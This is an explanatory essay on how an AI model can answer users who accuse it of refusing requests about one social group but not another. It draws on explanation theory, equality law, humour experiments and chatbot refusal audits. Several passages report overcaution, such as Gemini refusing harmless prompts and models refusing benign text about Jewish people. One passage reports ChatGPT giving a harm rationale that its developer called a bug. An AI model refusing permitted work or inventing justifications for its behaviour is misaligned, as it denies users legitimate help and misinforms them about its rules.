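# How an AI assistant should explain treating social groups differently when a user calls it inconsistent

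## The complaint and the ways an assistant can answer it

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to decline some requests, such as those for weapons instructions or for text that demeans people for their sex, religion or nationality. Sometimes an assistant writes a text about one social group but declines to write the same text about another. Some users notice this and object.

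A user asks an assistant for ten jokes about men and gets them. The user then asks, in the same words, for ten jokes about women. The assistant declines, saying that stereotypes are harmful. The user asks why it won't do for women what it just did for men.

This exchange is invented, but people have reported similar ones. When The College Fix asked ChatGPT for jokes about men and about women, it gave conflicting answers and responded to the request about women with a reminder about "inclusive and respectful language". In *Is ChatGPT Sexist?*, Austin describes asking for an article that argued against letting women run the world. ChatGPT wrote an essay on balanced leadership instead, then deleted it and cited a violation. When Austin made the same request about men, ChatGPT wrote the article, with a headline.

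When an assistant refuses a request about one group and grants the same request about another, for whatever reason, the pattern is usually called selective refusal. If the assistant does this because it judges that one request is more likely to cause harm, or would cause more of it, the narrower term is harm-based asymmetry. Researchers test for unequal treatment with paired prompts, which are identical except for the group they name. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, used such pairs of hostile prompts and found that refusals often depended on the group. Men and women were both among the groups the models refused least, so the pair of joke requests is a convenient example but probably not a typical one.

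### What the user is asking

"Why did you refuse?" and "why did you refuse this one and not that one?" are different questions, and a good answer to one can be useless as an answer to the other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys what philosophers and psychologists know about everyday explanation. A main finding is that people mostly want to know why one thing happened (the "fact") instead of another thing they expected (the "foil"). In Miller's example, Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. That explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either.

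An answer to "why this rather than that?" is a contrastive explanation, and it has to name a difference between the two cases. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton argues that this difference must be a cause in one case that has no counterpart in the other. He imagines that Smith has contracted paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones has not. If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones didn't, that explains why only Smith fell ill. If Jones had it too, it is still a cause of Smith's illness, but it doesn't explain the contrast.

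"Stereotypes are harmful" fails this test because it applies to both requests. Jokes about men also rely on stereotypes, and the assistant has just written ten of them. The statement may be true, and concern about stereotypes may be part of why the assistant refused, but it doesn't explain why the assistant treated the two requests differently.

The assistant also fails to answer the complaint if it replies that jokes about women can demean women, though the failure is less obvious because the reply mentions only women and so seems to identify a difference. The reply would even satisfy an earlier account by another philosopher, David Lewis. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis argues that we explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing a cause of the first that would not have been a cause of the second. Concern about demeaning women would hardly have caused a refusal to joke about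 men. Lipton objects that this condition is too easy to meet. Smith's syphilis would never have caused Jones's paresis, but it doesn't explain why Smith rather than Jones has paresis if Jones also has syphilis. Similarly, the assistant could have been concerned about demeaning men, and the user wants to know why that concern didn't lead it to refuse jokes about them.

A claim such as "jokes about women feed discrimination at work, and jokes about men do so much less" would pass because it names a difference, though it may be false, or true but too weak to justify the refusal. As Lipton concedes, two real cases almost never differ in only one respect. Here, the request about women also came later in the conversation. An assistant can therefore point to a real difference that had nothing to do with its refusal.

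Not every philosopher accepts that explanation works by contrast. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports David-Hillel Ruben's view that traditional theories can handle contrasts well enough without a special account. The dispute matters little here, because this user has stated the contrast outright.

The user's "why" is also ambiguous. Miller distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. A justification shows why the decision is a good one, and need not describe how it was reached. Someone who complains of inconsistency probably wants both. "The training examples contained more refusals about women" might be a complete explanation without justifying anything. The point about discrimination might be a decent justification but a false account of what happened inside the model.

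### Three possible causes of the difference

The difference between the two answers could come from a rule that someone chose, a side effect of training, or chance. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Miller cites, noticed that "why" can mean "what for?" or "how come?". Ball bearings are round because a designer made them that way for a purpose, while planets are round because of physics, not for any purpose. A refusal that follows a chosen rule has a purpose, like the ball bearing's shape. In that case, somebody at the developer decided that jokes about women call for more care than jokes about men, for reasons that the assistant can report and the user can dispute.

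An assistant may treat social groups differently as an unintended side effect of its training. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes how this can happen. A model first learns to predict text from a large part of the internet. Human reviewers then rate sample answers, using guidelines that cover only a few categories, and the model generalises from their ratings to requests that no reviewer saw. Even-handed guidelines could still produce lopsided results, for example if reviewers saw many hostile jokes about women and hardly any about men. The guidelines told reviewers not to favour any political group, and OpenAI called the biases that might emerge anyway "bugs, not features".

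Google had to explain something similar a year later, after its Gemini assistant mishandled requests for pictures of people. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, wrote that Google had not wanted the model to refuse pictures of any particular group, but that over time it had become far more cautious than the company intended and had refused some harmless prompts entirely. Companies have an interest in calling embarrassing results accidental, so such statements are weaker evidence than the training instructions would be. It is still plausible that a model could become more cautious than its developer intended.

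Chance can also make an assistant's answers differ. A language model picks each word partly at random, favoring likelier words, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. The same prompt can therefore be refused once and answered the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, at different temperatures and with different random seeds. Depending on the model, the outcome (refusal, partial answer or full answer) changed at least once for 18 to 28 percent of the prompts. Even at temperature zero, it changed for 5 to 12 percent, though part of that came from inconsistent grading by the model that scored the responses. In the one model Larsen examined by topic, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and requests about self-harm were the most stable. Larsen takes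 this to mean that outcomes vary more when it is unclear what counts as harmful. Jokes about women seem to be such a case, although Larsen tested neither jokes nor matching requests about different groups, and the large commercial assistants may be more consistent.

Chance alone could make an assistant look biased. If an assistant has no tendency to favour either sex and refuses any request of this kind one time in five, 16 percent (0.8 × 0.2) of the users who send the pair will get the jokes about men and a refusal for women. Another 16 percent will get the reverse, so 32 percent will have a screenshot that looks like a double standard.

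Repeating the test helps show whether a difference is due to chance. Austin tried two wordings and got the same split both times. If an assistant had equal refusal rates for both sexes and its answers were independent, it would produce those four answers at most one time in sixteen. The answers may not have been independent if they came from a single conversation. People also tend to publish striking results. Israel National News carried a report that ChatGPT told jokes about Jews but refused to tell them about Muslims. Some commenters then found that it refused jokes about every religious group, while others still got inconsistent answers, and nobody established the cause.

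When chance did produce the split, the contrastive question has no positive answer. Lewis argues that we can describe the history that led to a chance event, but the other outcome would have had the same history. The assistant can still truthfully say that there was no reason, and this is informative in the way that "just coincidence" is informative to someone who suspects a plot.

An assistant can honestly defend the difference as a policy only if somebody adopted that policy. In March 2025, for example, ChatGPT's new image generator would draw a "sexy man" but not a "sexy woman". According to NDTV, ChatGPT refused, saying that the image "goes against our policy". International Business Times' *ChatGPT's New Image Generator Faces Backlash for 'Sexy Men Only' Bug* describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT, asked about the distinction, also gave a reason based on harm, pointing to sexualization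 and objectification, which most often concern women. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then responded to the complaint by saying that this was a bug, that the image should be allowed and that the company would fix it. ChatGPT's reason had the right form because it named a difference between the sexes, but it did not reflect anything OpenAI wanted.

Outsiders can check an assistant's behavior more easily when its developer publishes the rules it is meant to follow. Joanne Jang of OpenAI described this as one benefit of the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Jang told Fox News that models are rarely deterministic.

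If a developer discovers a side effect, thinks it over and decides to keep it, it becomes a rule that the assistant can defend as one. Until then the defence is a guess, even if the harm it describes is real. Lewis counts this as a way of explaining badly, because the explainer had no good grounds for believing the information, though it may be correct.

### Five replies

The assistant in the example has roughly five replies open to it.

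| Reply | Sample |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | I'm sorry, but I can't write those. Is there something else you would like? |
| Policy-based reason | My guidelines don't allow jokes that demean women. I have to keep to them. |
| Harm reason, stated as settled | Jokes about women do more damage than jokes about men, because they feed discrimination that women still face. That is why I wrote the first set and not the second. |
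| Harm reason, with the dispute admitted | I held back because jokes about women may feed discrimination that men mostly don't face. People disagree about whether that justifies treating your two requests differently, and you may think it doesn't. |
| Correction | You're right, I treated two matching requests differently and shouldn't have. Here are ten jokes about women in the same spirit as the ten about men. |

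A bare refusal gives no reason, so it doesn't answer the user's question. With a policy-based reason, the assistant cites the developer's rules. This answers the question only if the rules treat the sexes differently, and then the user will want to know why they do. Both harm reasons are kinds of ethics-based reason, in which the assistant describes the requested act as harmful or wrong. They rest on the same claim about harm but differ in how certain the assistant says it is that the claim settles the matter.

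The assistant can also correct itself by declining both requests. The second sentence of the sample would then be something like "I'd rather not write this kind of joke about either sex, so I should have declined the first time too." This treats both sexes equally in principle, but the assistant has already written ten jokes about men. Either version of the correction is appropriate if the difference in treatment was a side effect or an accident of sampling. If the developer chose an asymmetric rule, an assistant that corrects itself misrepresents the rule and drops it because one person complained.

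The assistant can combine most of these answers with partial compliance, giving a general version or part of what the user asked for and withholding the part it judges harmful. It might write ten jokes about women's everyday lives but none about women being stupid or driving badly. The user can still ask whether the assistant applied the same standard to the jokes about men.

Choosing among the replies means judging both whether a reply is true and whether it satisfies anyone, and writers on explanation weigh these differently. Miller allows that when an AI system explains itself to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation might in some cases be better than the true cause. Lewis gives an explanation no credit for telling people what they hope to hear. I think Lewis's position is better for complaints about bias, because a user who can rerun the pair of prompts can find out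 that a convincing explanation is false.

### What would count as a good reply, and where the evidence comes from

Social psychology has three terms for what a reply might achieve besides being true. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how someone makes a decision, rather than of the decision itself. The user may accept not getting ten jokes and still resent that the assistant held the two requests to different standards. Informational justice is the perceived adequacy and honesty of the explanation. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and deserves to be followed. A user might find the explanation candid and still deny that a software company has the right to decide which jokes are acceptable.

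A direct test of the five replies would be simple to design. Researchers would show people the unequal pair, give each person one of the replies at random, and ask how fair, honest and legitimate the treatment seemed. Most of the available evidence is less direct. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) comes fairly close. Its participants rated hiring and bail algorithms on several kinds of fairness. Explicit mention of injustice in bail decisions led them to rate the algorithms as less fair in procedure, outcome and treatment of persons, though the effects were small. But the participants were judging algorithms that had not turned down a request of theirs or explained a decision to them.

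The rest of the evidence has to come from experiments on explained refusals, research on courts and employers, studies of how people react to group-based policies, and records of what happens when social media platforms remove posts. Each resembles the joke example only in part. Experiments on refusals can use real chatbots but don't always compare the refusal with a similar request that was granted. Courts and employers decide far more serious matters than a request for ten jokes, and people who lose out can seldom see the same decision made again with one word changed, whereas an assistant's user can do that in seconds.

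## Whether a difference in harm justifies different treatment

A user who complains of inconsistency relies on the principle that we should treat like cases alike. An assistant that responds by pointing to a difference in harm usually accepts this principle but denies that the cases are alike. Jokes about men and jokes about women are alike in some ways and different in others, so the disagreement is about which similarities and differences matter.

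In 1982 the legal scholar Peter Westen argued that the principle of equality cannot settle this question. In his view, it has lasted for thousands of years because it is empty. Someone has to bring in outside values to say which people and which treatments are alike, and those values determine the answer. Burton, in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, quotes Westen's conclusion that statements of equality reduce to simpler statements of rights, and that equality should be "banished from moral and legal discourse as an explanatory norm".

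The jokes illustrate Westen's point. If an assistant should never mock people for their sex, it was wrong to write the jokes about men. If it should write any joke a user requests unless the joke is cruel, it was probably wrong to refuse the jokes about women. Either rule identifies the mistake without comparing the two requests, and a user who says only "you were inconsistent" hasn't said which answer was wrong.

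*In Defense of Equality*, a reply to Westen, accepts that equality is insufficient by itself but argues that it is still necessary, because no other concept shows that different treatment matters at all. On this view, if a user shows that the assistant treated two requests differently when only the group changed, the assistant owes the user a reason, but it doesn't necessarily have to write the jokes.

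Other critics of Westen imagine a judge who has given one of two equally guilty twins probation but thinks probation is the wrong sentence. The judge still seems to have some reason to give the other twin probation too, and that reason can't be that probation is correct. An assistant that regrets its jokes about men is in a similar position. But the judge's leniency benefits the second twin, who would otherwise have the complaint, while writing the jokes about women for consistency would benefit the user and leave women to bear whatever harm the jokes do.

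### The case for asymmetry

Mari Matsuda, also a legal scholar, made an influential case for asymmetry in a 1989 article on racist speech. She wanted American law to punish a narrow class of racist messages that courts treated as protected by the First Amendment, the free speech clause of the US Constitution. A message would have to meet all three of these conditions:

- It says that a racial group is inferior.
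- It targets a historically oppressed group.
- It is persecutory, hateful and degrading.

The asymmetry comes from the condition about oppression. Matsuda argues that racism is a structure that keeps some groups below others, not just dislike of a race, and that racist speech helps maintain it, together with discrimination and violence. Matsuda admits that an insult to a member of a dominant group also hurts, but argues that the harm differs in degree because nothing else in society reinforces the insult and the target can more easily retreat to friendly company. Critics asked how anyone could know which groups are oppressed. Matsuda answered that courts establish difficult facts all the time, and that wealth, mobility, health and survival are reasonable indicators.

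American constitutional lawyers call this general idea antisubordination. *The American Civil Rights Tradition* (Balkin and Siegel, 2003) compares it with anticlassification, the principle that sorting people by race or sex is wrong, whereas antisubordination objects to keeping a group down. *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization* (Siegel, 2011) describes anticlassification as concerned with individuals and antisubordination as concerned with inequalities in the status of groups. *Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction* describes an early version of antisubordination by the legal scholar Owen Fiss, who wanted courts to forbid laws that damage the status of disadvantaged groups. The principle can also apply to speech, since *Putting Down* defines subordination to include treating people as inferior because of the community they belong to.

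The two principles often rule out the same practices. Driver (2024) gives the example of racially segregated schools, which classified children by race and also implied that Black people were inferior. The principles conflict when a rule classifies people to protect a group of lower status, which is why affirmative action divides supporters of the two principles. An assistant that refuses jokes about women to protect them is applying this kind of rule on a very small scale.

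Matsuda's own proposal, however, would leave most jokes legal. It concerns race, and it permits satire and stereotyping that avoid persecutory language. Matsuda wanted people to answer such speech with criticism, persuasion and boycotts. A company may decline to write much that the law permits. But a developer that cites Matsuda's reason for treating groups differently should notice how narrowly she applied it.

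Who is speaking also matters. When Matsuda tolerates hateful speech about dominant groups, she has in mind speech by people those groups have oppressed. Audiences seem to make a related distinction. In three studies, Thai, Borgella and Sanchez found that people reacted better to a disparaging joke when the teller belonged to the group it disparaged. An assistant belongs to no such group and usually can't tell whether its user does, so it can't defend its jokes about men as the anger of the oppressed. It can defend them only by how they affect men.

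### The case for one rule

Someone who favours formal equality can accept that some insults do more harm than others, and that a model should distinguish between groups where the distinction is warranted (an ability researchers test for and call difference awareness), but still object that group membership is a crude proxy for vulnerability. A joke about useless fathers may reach a man who has just lost custody of his children, while a joke about women drivers may reach a woman who races cars and finds it funny. Matsuda's answer is that even the lucky members of a subordinated group feel the effects of its low status. Campos, in *Subordination and the Fortuity of Our Circumstances*, would instead define the harm of subordination by a person's position in society rather than by group. That would be more accurate, but it doesn't help an assistant much, because a request for jokes about women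 in general doesn't identify anyone whose position it could assess.

Treating groups asymmetrically also requires someone to rank them. *Racial Justice in the Age of Diversity* finds the fullest theory behind the Supreme Court's turn away from antisubordination in Justice Lewis Powell's opinion in *Bakke*, a 1978 university admissions case. Powell objected that judges would have to decide which groups had suffered enough to deserve special protection, and revise the list as the groups' fortunes changed. A developer would face the same problem with many more groups, and without a public hearing where low-ranked groups could object. Even Matsuda's indicators can give conflicting rankings, since men on average have more wealth than women but women on average live longer.

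A group's social position also varies from place to place. Matsuda acknowledges that Catholics face little discrimination in some communities and vicious bigotry in others. A court knows where it sits and who the parties are, but an assistant may answer the same request in many countries, and the user may post the result in any of them.

Having one rule for everybody also lets users predict what the assistant will do. According to Huq (2024), the current Supreme Court praises anticlassification rules as "commonsense" for much the same reason, which is that judges can apply them almost mechanically. Huq thinks this simplicity is an illusion, because nobody can draw the boundary of a category such as race without a theory of what race is. An assistant would face the same problem once it moved beyond the easy pairs. For example, it would have to decide whether the counterpart of a joke about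 Jews is a joke about Christians or a joke about Italians. The argument from predictability is strongest in the running example, because men and women are about as clear a pair as there is.

A general rule can also protect people it wasn't written for. National Review's *A Colorblind Constitution Is Not Just a Partisan Pet Project* points out that the drafters of the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws, mainly wanted to help freed slaves but used race-neutral language. In 1886 the Supreme Court relied on the amendment to protect Chinese laundry owners in San Francisco, whom a list of vulnerable groups drawn up in 1868 might well have left out. But the laundry law the Court objected to was also race-neutral on its face, so neutral wording doesn't ensure equal treatment.

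Siegel identifies another position in the opinions of swing Justices, who sometimes upheld and sometimes restricted race-conscious measures because they worried about social division. Someone with that worry could agree that jokes about women do more harm and still want one rule, because they think a visible double standard turns men and women against each other. On this view, resentment is itself a harm to weigh against the harm that refusing those jokes prevents, but the argument doesn't establish which is larger.

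### What *Ames* decided

In June 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled on whether members of majority groups need stronger evidence to bring a discrimination case. Marlean Ames, a straight woman who worked for the Ohio Department of Youth Services, had sued it under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. According to the Supreme Court's *Ames v. OH Dept. of Youth Services*, the lower court required her, as a member of a majority group, to show "background circumstances" supporting a suspicion that her employer was the "unusual" one that discriminates against the majority.

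All nine Justices rejected the test. They held that the extra requirement conflicts with both the text of Title VII and the Court's precedents, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Ends Heightened Evidentiary Hurdle for "Majority Group" Plaintiffs* (2025) reports that five federal appeals circuits had imposed a heightened burden of this kind. The Court ruled only on what Ames had to prove at an early stage, and sent the case back without deciding whether anyone had discriminated against her.

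The decision therefore implies very little about speech. It interprets a statute about employers and does not govern which jokes a software company's product must write. The court also didn't say that discrimination against majorities is as common or as damaging as discrimination against minorities.

*Ames* is more useful as an analogy. The lower court's test used a generalisation about groups, that employers seldom discriminate against the majority, to require more proof from individual members of the majority. An assistant would do something similar if it assumed that jokes about women are harmful but required proof that jokes about men are. The same objection doesn't apply to an assistant that assesses the likely harm of both requests by the same standard of evidence and gets different answers. A supporter of anticlassification might still object to the result, but a supporter of harm-based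 asymmetry can accept everything in *Ames* and claim that the evidence differs for the two groups.

### Whether matching jokes do unequal harm

People who defend treating groups differently have not always tested their claims about harm. Bennett (2016), in *The Harm in Hate Speech*, complains that later supporters of regulation took for granted the harms that earlier scholars had postulated. There are at least some experiments on jokes. The most relevant are by the psychologist Thomas Ford and colleagues, who in 2014 compared the effects of jokes about different groups.

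Ford's theory is that disparaging jokes release existing prejudice rather than create it. People who already dislike a group usually restrain themselves because they expect disapproval. A joke signals that nobody is being serious, and prejudiced listeners take this as permission. The Conversation's *Q: Why did the woman cross the road?* compares social norms to a rubber band that sexist humour stretches to include behaviour normally outside it.

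The effect should therefore depend on how settled the norm is. Society condemns prejudice against some groups, such as nurses, almost unanimously, and it approves of hostility to others, such as terrorists. Other groups fall in between, because prejudice against them used to be acceptable and is becoming unacceptable. Ford's team put women, Muslims and gay people in this middle category, and predicted that only jokes about such groups would release prejudice.

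The researchers ran three experiments. In one, 101 non-Muslim Americans read anti-Muslim jokes, serious statements making the same points, or neutral jokes. They then read about a shop manager who kept a Muslim employee away from customers because of her burqa, and rated how bad they would feel if they had done the same. In another, 205 people played a prison warden and decided how much access Muslim or terrorist prisoners should have to things like showers, books and visits. In the last, 162 white heterosexual students divided budget cuts among student organisations, one of which was either a gay group or a "Southern Heritage" group that represented racists in the study.

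The table shows how strongly a participant's existing prejudice predicted a harsher response. Zero means no relationship, and a positive number means more prejudiced people were harsher (or, in the shop experiment, less ashamed).

| Target of the jokes and of the treatment | After jokes about that group | After neutral jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim employee | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Muslim prisoners | 0.68 | 0.36 |
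| Terrorist prisoners | −0.12 | 0.13 |
| Gay student group | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Racist student group | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Jokes about Muslims and gay people strengthened the link between prejudice and treatment. For terrorists and racists, none of the figures differed reliably from zero. But jokes about terrorists made prejudiced participants harsher towards Muslim prisoners (0.62), so a joke can affect a group it isn't about. In the shop experiment, serious anti-Muslim statements didn't have the effect the jokes had.

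This evidence supports the claim that matching jokes can have unequal effects, but it is weaker than it looks. In the prison and budget experiments, the jokes changed how strongly prejudice affected people's responses, but they didn't make people harsher on average. The student experiment had about 27 people in each of its six conditions, and its main result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). With groups that small, the 0.30 for the racist organisation could be chance or a real effect that the study was too small to confirm.

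The bigger problem for the joke example is the comparison groups. Ford's team compared jokes about Muslims with jokes about terrorists, and jokes about gay people with jokes about racists. They didn't test men, white people, Christians or any other ordinary high-status group, so the experiments can't show whether jokes about men release less hostility than jokes about women.

Ford's theory also differs somewhat from the antisubordination view, because it holds that a group is vulnerable when the norm protecting it is unsettled. Jokes would affect a group less if nearly everyone despised it, because people would already feel free to express their prejudice. Matsuda's view would give such a group the strongest protection. The two accounts lead to the same conclusion about American Muslims, but a developer that wanted a general rule would have to choose between them.

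*The effect of disparagement humor on the acceptability of prejudice*, a later pair of studies in Santiago, Chile, first measured how residents saw each group and then tested the jokes. Residents placed gay men in the middle category and regarded prejudice against politicians as completely acceptable. After reading jokes about gay men, participants found prejudice against gay men more acceptable. Jokes about politicians seem to have had no such effect, according to a summary by McLatchie and Thomae (2023) in *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity among men*. Politicians are a powerful group, so this is the nearest thing to a comparison of high and low status. But politicians also choose their profession, and most people feel free to insult them.

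McLatchie and Thomae's own experiments are a reason for caution about the whole literature. Thomae had co-written an earlier study of 107 men, which reported that sexist jokes made men with hostile attitudes to women more willing to say they would behave like the man in a date-rape scenario. McLatchie and Thomae repeated it twice, with 530 men in total, after registering their hypotheses and analysis plans. The effect did not appear in either replication, and both estimates were slightly in the opposite direction. When they combined the old and new data, the results were about 25 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. The replications had flaws, including a lack of attention checks, and McLatchie and Thomae say that their findings don't necessarily refute Ford's wider theory. The replications also tested a much more extreme outcome than budget cuts, and only jokes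 about women. But the original study was about as large as Ford's shop experiment, and effects reported in studies of that size often don't appear in larger ones.

Jokes might also harm their targets directly, without changing what anyone else does. In *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat* (2025), Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues showed 384 people a clip of about a minute by the comedian Anthony Jeselnik. Some saw jokes about his girlfriend, including a rape joke, and others saw jokes about babies on planes that an earlier panel had found equally offensive but not sexist. Women who saw the sexist clip were less interested in a leadership role than men who saw it (a difference of 0.37 standard deviations), while the other clip produced no gap. The difference between women who saw the sexist clip and women who saw the other, which is a more direct comparison,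 narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers had predicted from Ford's theory that the sexist clip would raise benevolent sexism, the attitude that women are delicate and need protecting, but it didn't do so in either sex.

This experiment suggests that jokes about women may slightly discourage women. Nobody in it watched jokes about men, so it doesn't show whether those would discourage men, perhaps in fields such as childcare where men face the stereotypes. A proper test would show some people jokes about women and others equally harsh jokes about men, then measure how both sexes felt and how participants treated each sex.

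### From jokes about women to jokes about religions

On the antisubordination view, the assistant has a reason to take more care with jokes about women, because women have long had lower status and still face discrimination that jokes may worsen. On the formal equality view, it should have written both sets of jokes or neither. The evidence makes the antisubordination argument plausible here but doesn't establish it, and any difference in harm between mild jokes about women and mild jokes about men is probably small.

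A small difference in harm between two requests is a poor reason to fulfill one and completely refuse the other. Suppose an assistant could score the expected harm of a text from 0 to 10, and refused everything above 5. If jokes about men scored 4.9 and jokes about women 5.1, it would write the first set and refuse the second, and the user would see a double standard far larger than the difference in harm. Writing both sets, with slightly gentler jokes about women, would be more proportionate.

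The case for treating groups differently is stronger when the user asks for something more pointed than "ten jokes about women", such as jokes for a company dinner about why women shouldn't be managers. The difference in harm then comes as much from the content and the setting as from the group. Jokes about why men shouldn't work with children deserve similar caution if they are for a nursery with one male employee.

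Religions are harder to compare because the same group can be a majority in one country and a minority in another. Suppose an assistant writes jokes about Hindus for a user but refuses to write the same jokes about Muslims. Hindus are the majority in India but a minority in Pakistan, where most people are Muslim. If the assistant ranked the two groups by their position in the United States, it could cite Ford's experiments on Muslims, but those experiments didn't include Hindus, and the ranking would make little sense to a Hindu in Karachi. If it ranked them by their position in the user's country, it would refuse to write jokes in one country that it wrote in the other, even though people could share them across the border in seconds. It would also have to guess whether a user in London was writing for an audience there or for relatives abroad.

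An antisubordination theorist could reply that the assistant should decide by context, as Matsuda does in hard cases. That is reasonable when the user supplies the context, for example by saying that the jokes are for a rally in a town where one of the two groups is a frightened minority. Without it, the assistant has no good basis for ranking the two religions and would do better to apply Matsuda's other tests to both. It would decline jokes that call believers inferior or are hateful and degrading, and write the rest.

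## What tests of chatbots show about unequal treatment of groups

Researchers can measure whether an assistant treats groups differently, though whether it should is a moral question. They have found that chatbots refuse hostile requests about some groups more often than the same requests about others. The clearest differences in how chatbots treat men and women are in the tone of their advice. Researchers have also found that chatbots sometimes treat groups the same when there is a good reason to distinguish between them.

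### How a paired-prompt audit works

Most of this evidence comes from paired prompts, and a typical audit has five steps:

1. Researchers collect requests that could be about any group, such as a request for an essay on why members of the group shouldn't hold important jobs in tech firms. They leave the name of the group blank.
2. They fill in the blank with each group in turn, changing nothing else.
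3. They send every version to the chatbot, ideally several times, because its answers vary by chance.
4. People or another language model label each answer as a refusal, a partial refusal or compliance.
5. The researchers compare the refusal rates and test whether chance could explain the differences.

Suppose a chatbot refuses 400 of 800 requests about one group (50 percent) and 320 of the same 800 requests when they are about another group (40 percent). If it were equally likely to refuse requests about either group, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points, so a gap of 10 is strong evidence of unequal treatment.

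Khorramrouz and Levy combined 800 templates with 41 groups (21 nationalities, ten religions, five genders and five sexual orientations) to make 32,800 prompts. They took the templates from an existing collection, choosing short prompts that could apply to anyone, and ran the experiment once. The software that labelled the answers identified full refusals very accurately but often mistook compliance for partial refusal, so the figures for full refusals are more reliable.

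### Which groups chatbots refuse to attack

Khorramrouz and Levy tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, and the three models agreed on much of the ranking.

| Category | Refused most | Refused least |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French people |
| Religion | Jews, Muslims | Taoists, followed by atheists and Christians |
| Gender | Transgender men, transgender women | Men, women |
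| Sexual orientation | Differed by model | Heterosexual people |

Only GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference between genders (p = 0.087). If it had treated all five genders alike, chance would have produced differences at least this large about 9 percent of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5 percent to call a difference significant. This result doesn't prove that GPT-4o treated them equally. The test didn't account for the answers for every gender coming from the same templates, so it could have missed a small difference that a paired comparison would find.

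When Khorramrouz and Levy combined categories, they found a hint that models are slightly more careful about women than about men. The refusal rate for combinations with men, such as "American men", matched the lower of the rates for the two parts, while the rate for combinations with women matched the higher one.

Refusals also differed in length. Khorramrouz and Levy took prompts that a model had refused for every group in a category and compared the lengths of the refusals. On average, refusals to attack men were longer than refusals to attack the other genders. Lengths differed significantly in every category for every model, except for sexual orientation in Llama. Two users who are both refused can therefore still be treated unequally, if one gets a paragraph and the other gets a single sentence. The researchers did not analyse what the longer refusals contained, so it is unclear whether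 the extra words gave reasons.

These three models are now old. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 models that anyone can download, using more than 7 million answers. Many of these models are also small or dated, but the audit measured how often they refuse harmless text about a group, which Khorramrouz and Levy did not. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6 percent of the harmless prompts in a large collection of statements about groups. It refused 16.3 percent of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5 percent of those that mentioned Latinos. When a related model was given a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish, it declined to write anything that might seem discriminatory.

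Al Hasan and Biswas also corrected for differences in the share of toxic prompts about each group. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of toxic prompts and 10 percent of harmless ones, whichever group they are about. If 80 percent of the test prompts about one group are toxic and only 20 percent of those about another, the model will refuse 74 percent of the prompts about the first group and 26 percent of those about the second, even though it is unbiased. Recalculating both rates for the same mix of toxic and harmless prompts removes the gap. In the real data, the correction was at most about 2 percentage points in the examples they give. Paired prompts avoid the problem because every group gets the same requests.

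The audit's other main finding, that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups, is less certain. The most striking figure comes from a single small Indian model, Airavata, which wrote harmful text in response to 9 percent of the toxic prompts about mental disability, compared with about 4 percent across all groups. The two language models that graded the answers also often gave different grades for harmfulness. One flagged harmful text in 0.11 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to toxic prompts, and the other flagged it in 1.12 percent. Their grades matched almost perfectly for refusals of harmless prompts, so the findings about Jewish people and Latinos are more certain.

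### Harsher advice for men

An assistant can also treat groups unequally without refusing anything. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 pairs of messages in which someone describes their own bad behaviour and asks what the chatbot thinks. In one pair, the writer has taken money meant for feeding bees over the winter, spent it on something else, and told their partner to trust them. One version begins "I am a man" and mentions a girlfriend, and the other begins "I am a woman" and mentions a boyfriend.

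All ten models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, were harsher on men. In the scenarios about couples, the models used 3.3 more punitive words on average when replying to men than to women, and rated the situation 0.4 points more serious on a five-point scale. Replies to women contained more sympathy and more possible reasons for their behavior. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for how close a reply came to putting all the responsibility on the writer.

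| Model | Couples: man / woman | Public conflicts: man / woman |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90 / 68 | 78 / 76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89 / 67 | 61 / 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85 / 61 | 71 / 66 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 77 / 39 | 71 / 68 |
| Kimi-2.5 | 96 / 88 | 84 / 83 |

Across all ten models, the gap averaged 23 points in scenarios about couples and 6 in scenarios about public conflicts, such as disputes at work. In the couple scenarios, changing the writer's sex also changes the partner's, so the comparison is between a man who wrongs a woman and a woman who wrongs a man. In the public scenarios, only the writer's sex changes, and the other person's is unstated. Much of the larger gap may therefore depend on the victim's sex, but it could also come from the romantic setting, because the two kinds of scenario differ in both ways.

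Gemini 3 Pro scored the replies, although it was also one of the models tested. When the researchers used GPT-5.4 instead, 97.5 percent of the gaps were in the same direction. Three people also compared 200 pairs of replies without knowing the writer's sex, and the majority agreed with the automatic scores about 80 percent of the time. The measurements therefore seem sound, and they come from much newer models than the refusal audits. But GAMA-Bench covers people who have done something wrong and ask for a judgment, so it doesn't show that these models would write jokes about men and refuse to write them about women.

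### When equal treatment is the mistake

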